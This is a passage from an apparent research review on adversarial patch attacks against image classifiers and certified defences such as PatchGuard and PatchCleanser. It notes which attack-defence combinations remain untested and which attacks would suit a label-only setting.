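None of these papers tests Patch-RS against a patch-trained network, PatchGuard or PatchCleanser. For its small untargeted patch, the certificates at least limit the possible damage. Its larger targeted and universal patches are untested, and the guarantees at the 2% setting don't cover them. No tests of TPA against these three defences are reported either. PatchCleanser would be the most informative, because TPA can add patches until no single mask covers them all. STROKE has been tested against PatchGuard, but not against PatchCleanser or LOAP-based training. LOAP has been tested against PatchCleanser, but only with patches made for the undefended network.

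Some of these tests would need a modified attack. PatchCleanser decides by comparing labels, so a service that uses it would naturally return a label without scores, and without scores Patch-RS and TPA lose much or all of their signal. DevoPatch, which needs only labels, would be better suited to this test. It places a single rectangle, which suits PatchCleanser's masks, but its untargeted patches covered 10% of the image on average, five times the area in PatchCleanser's ImageNet guarantee.
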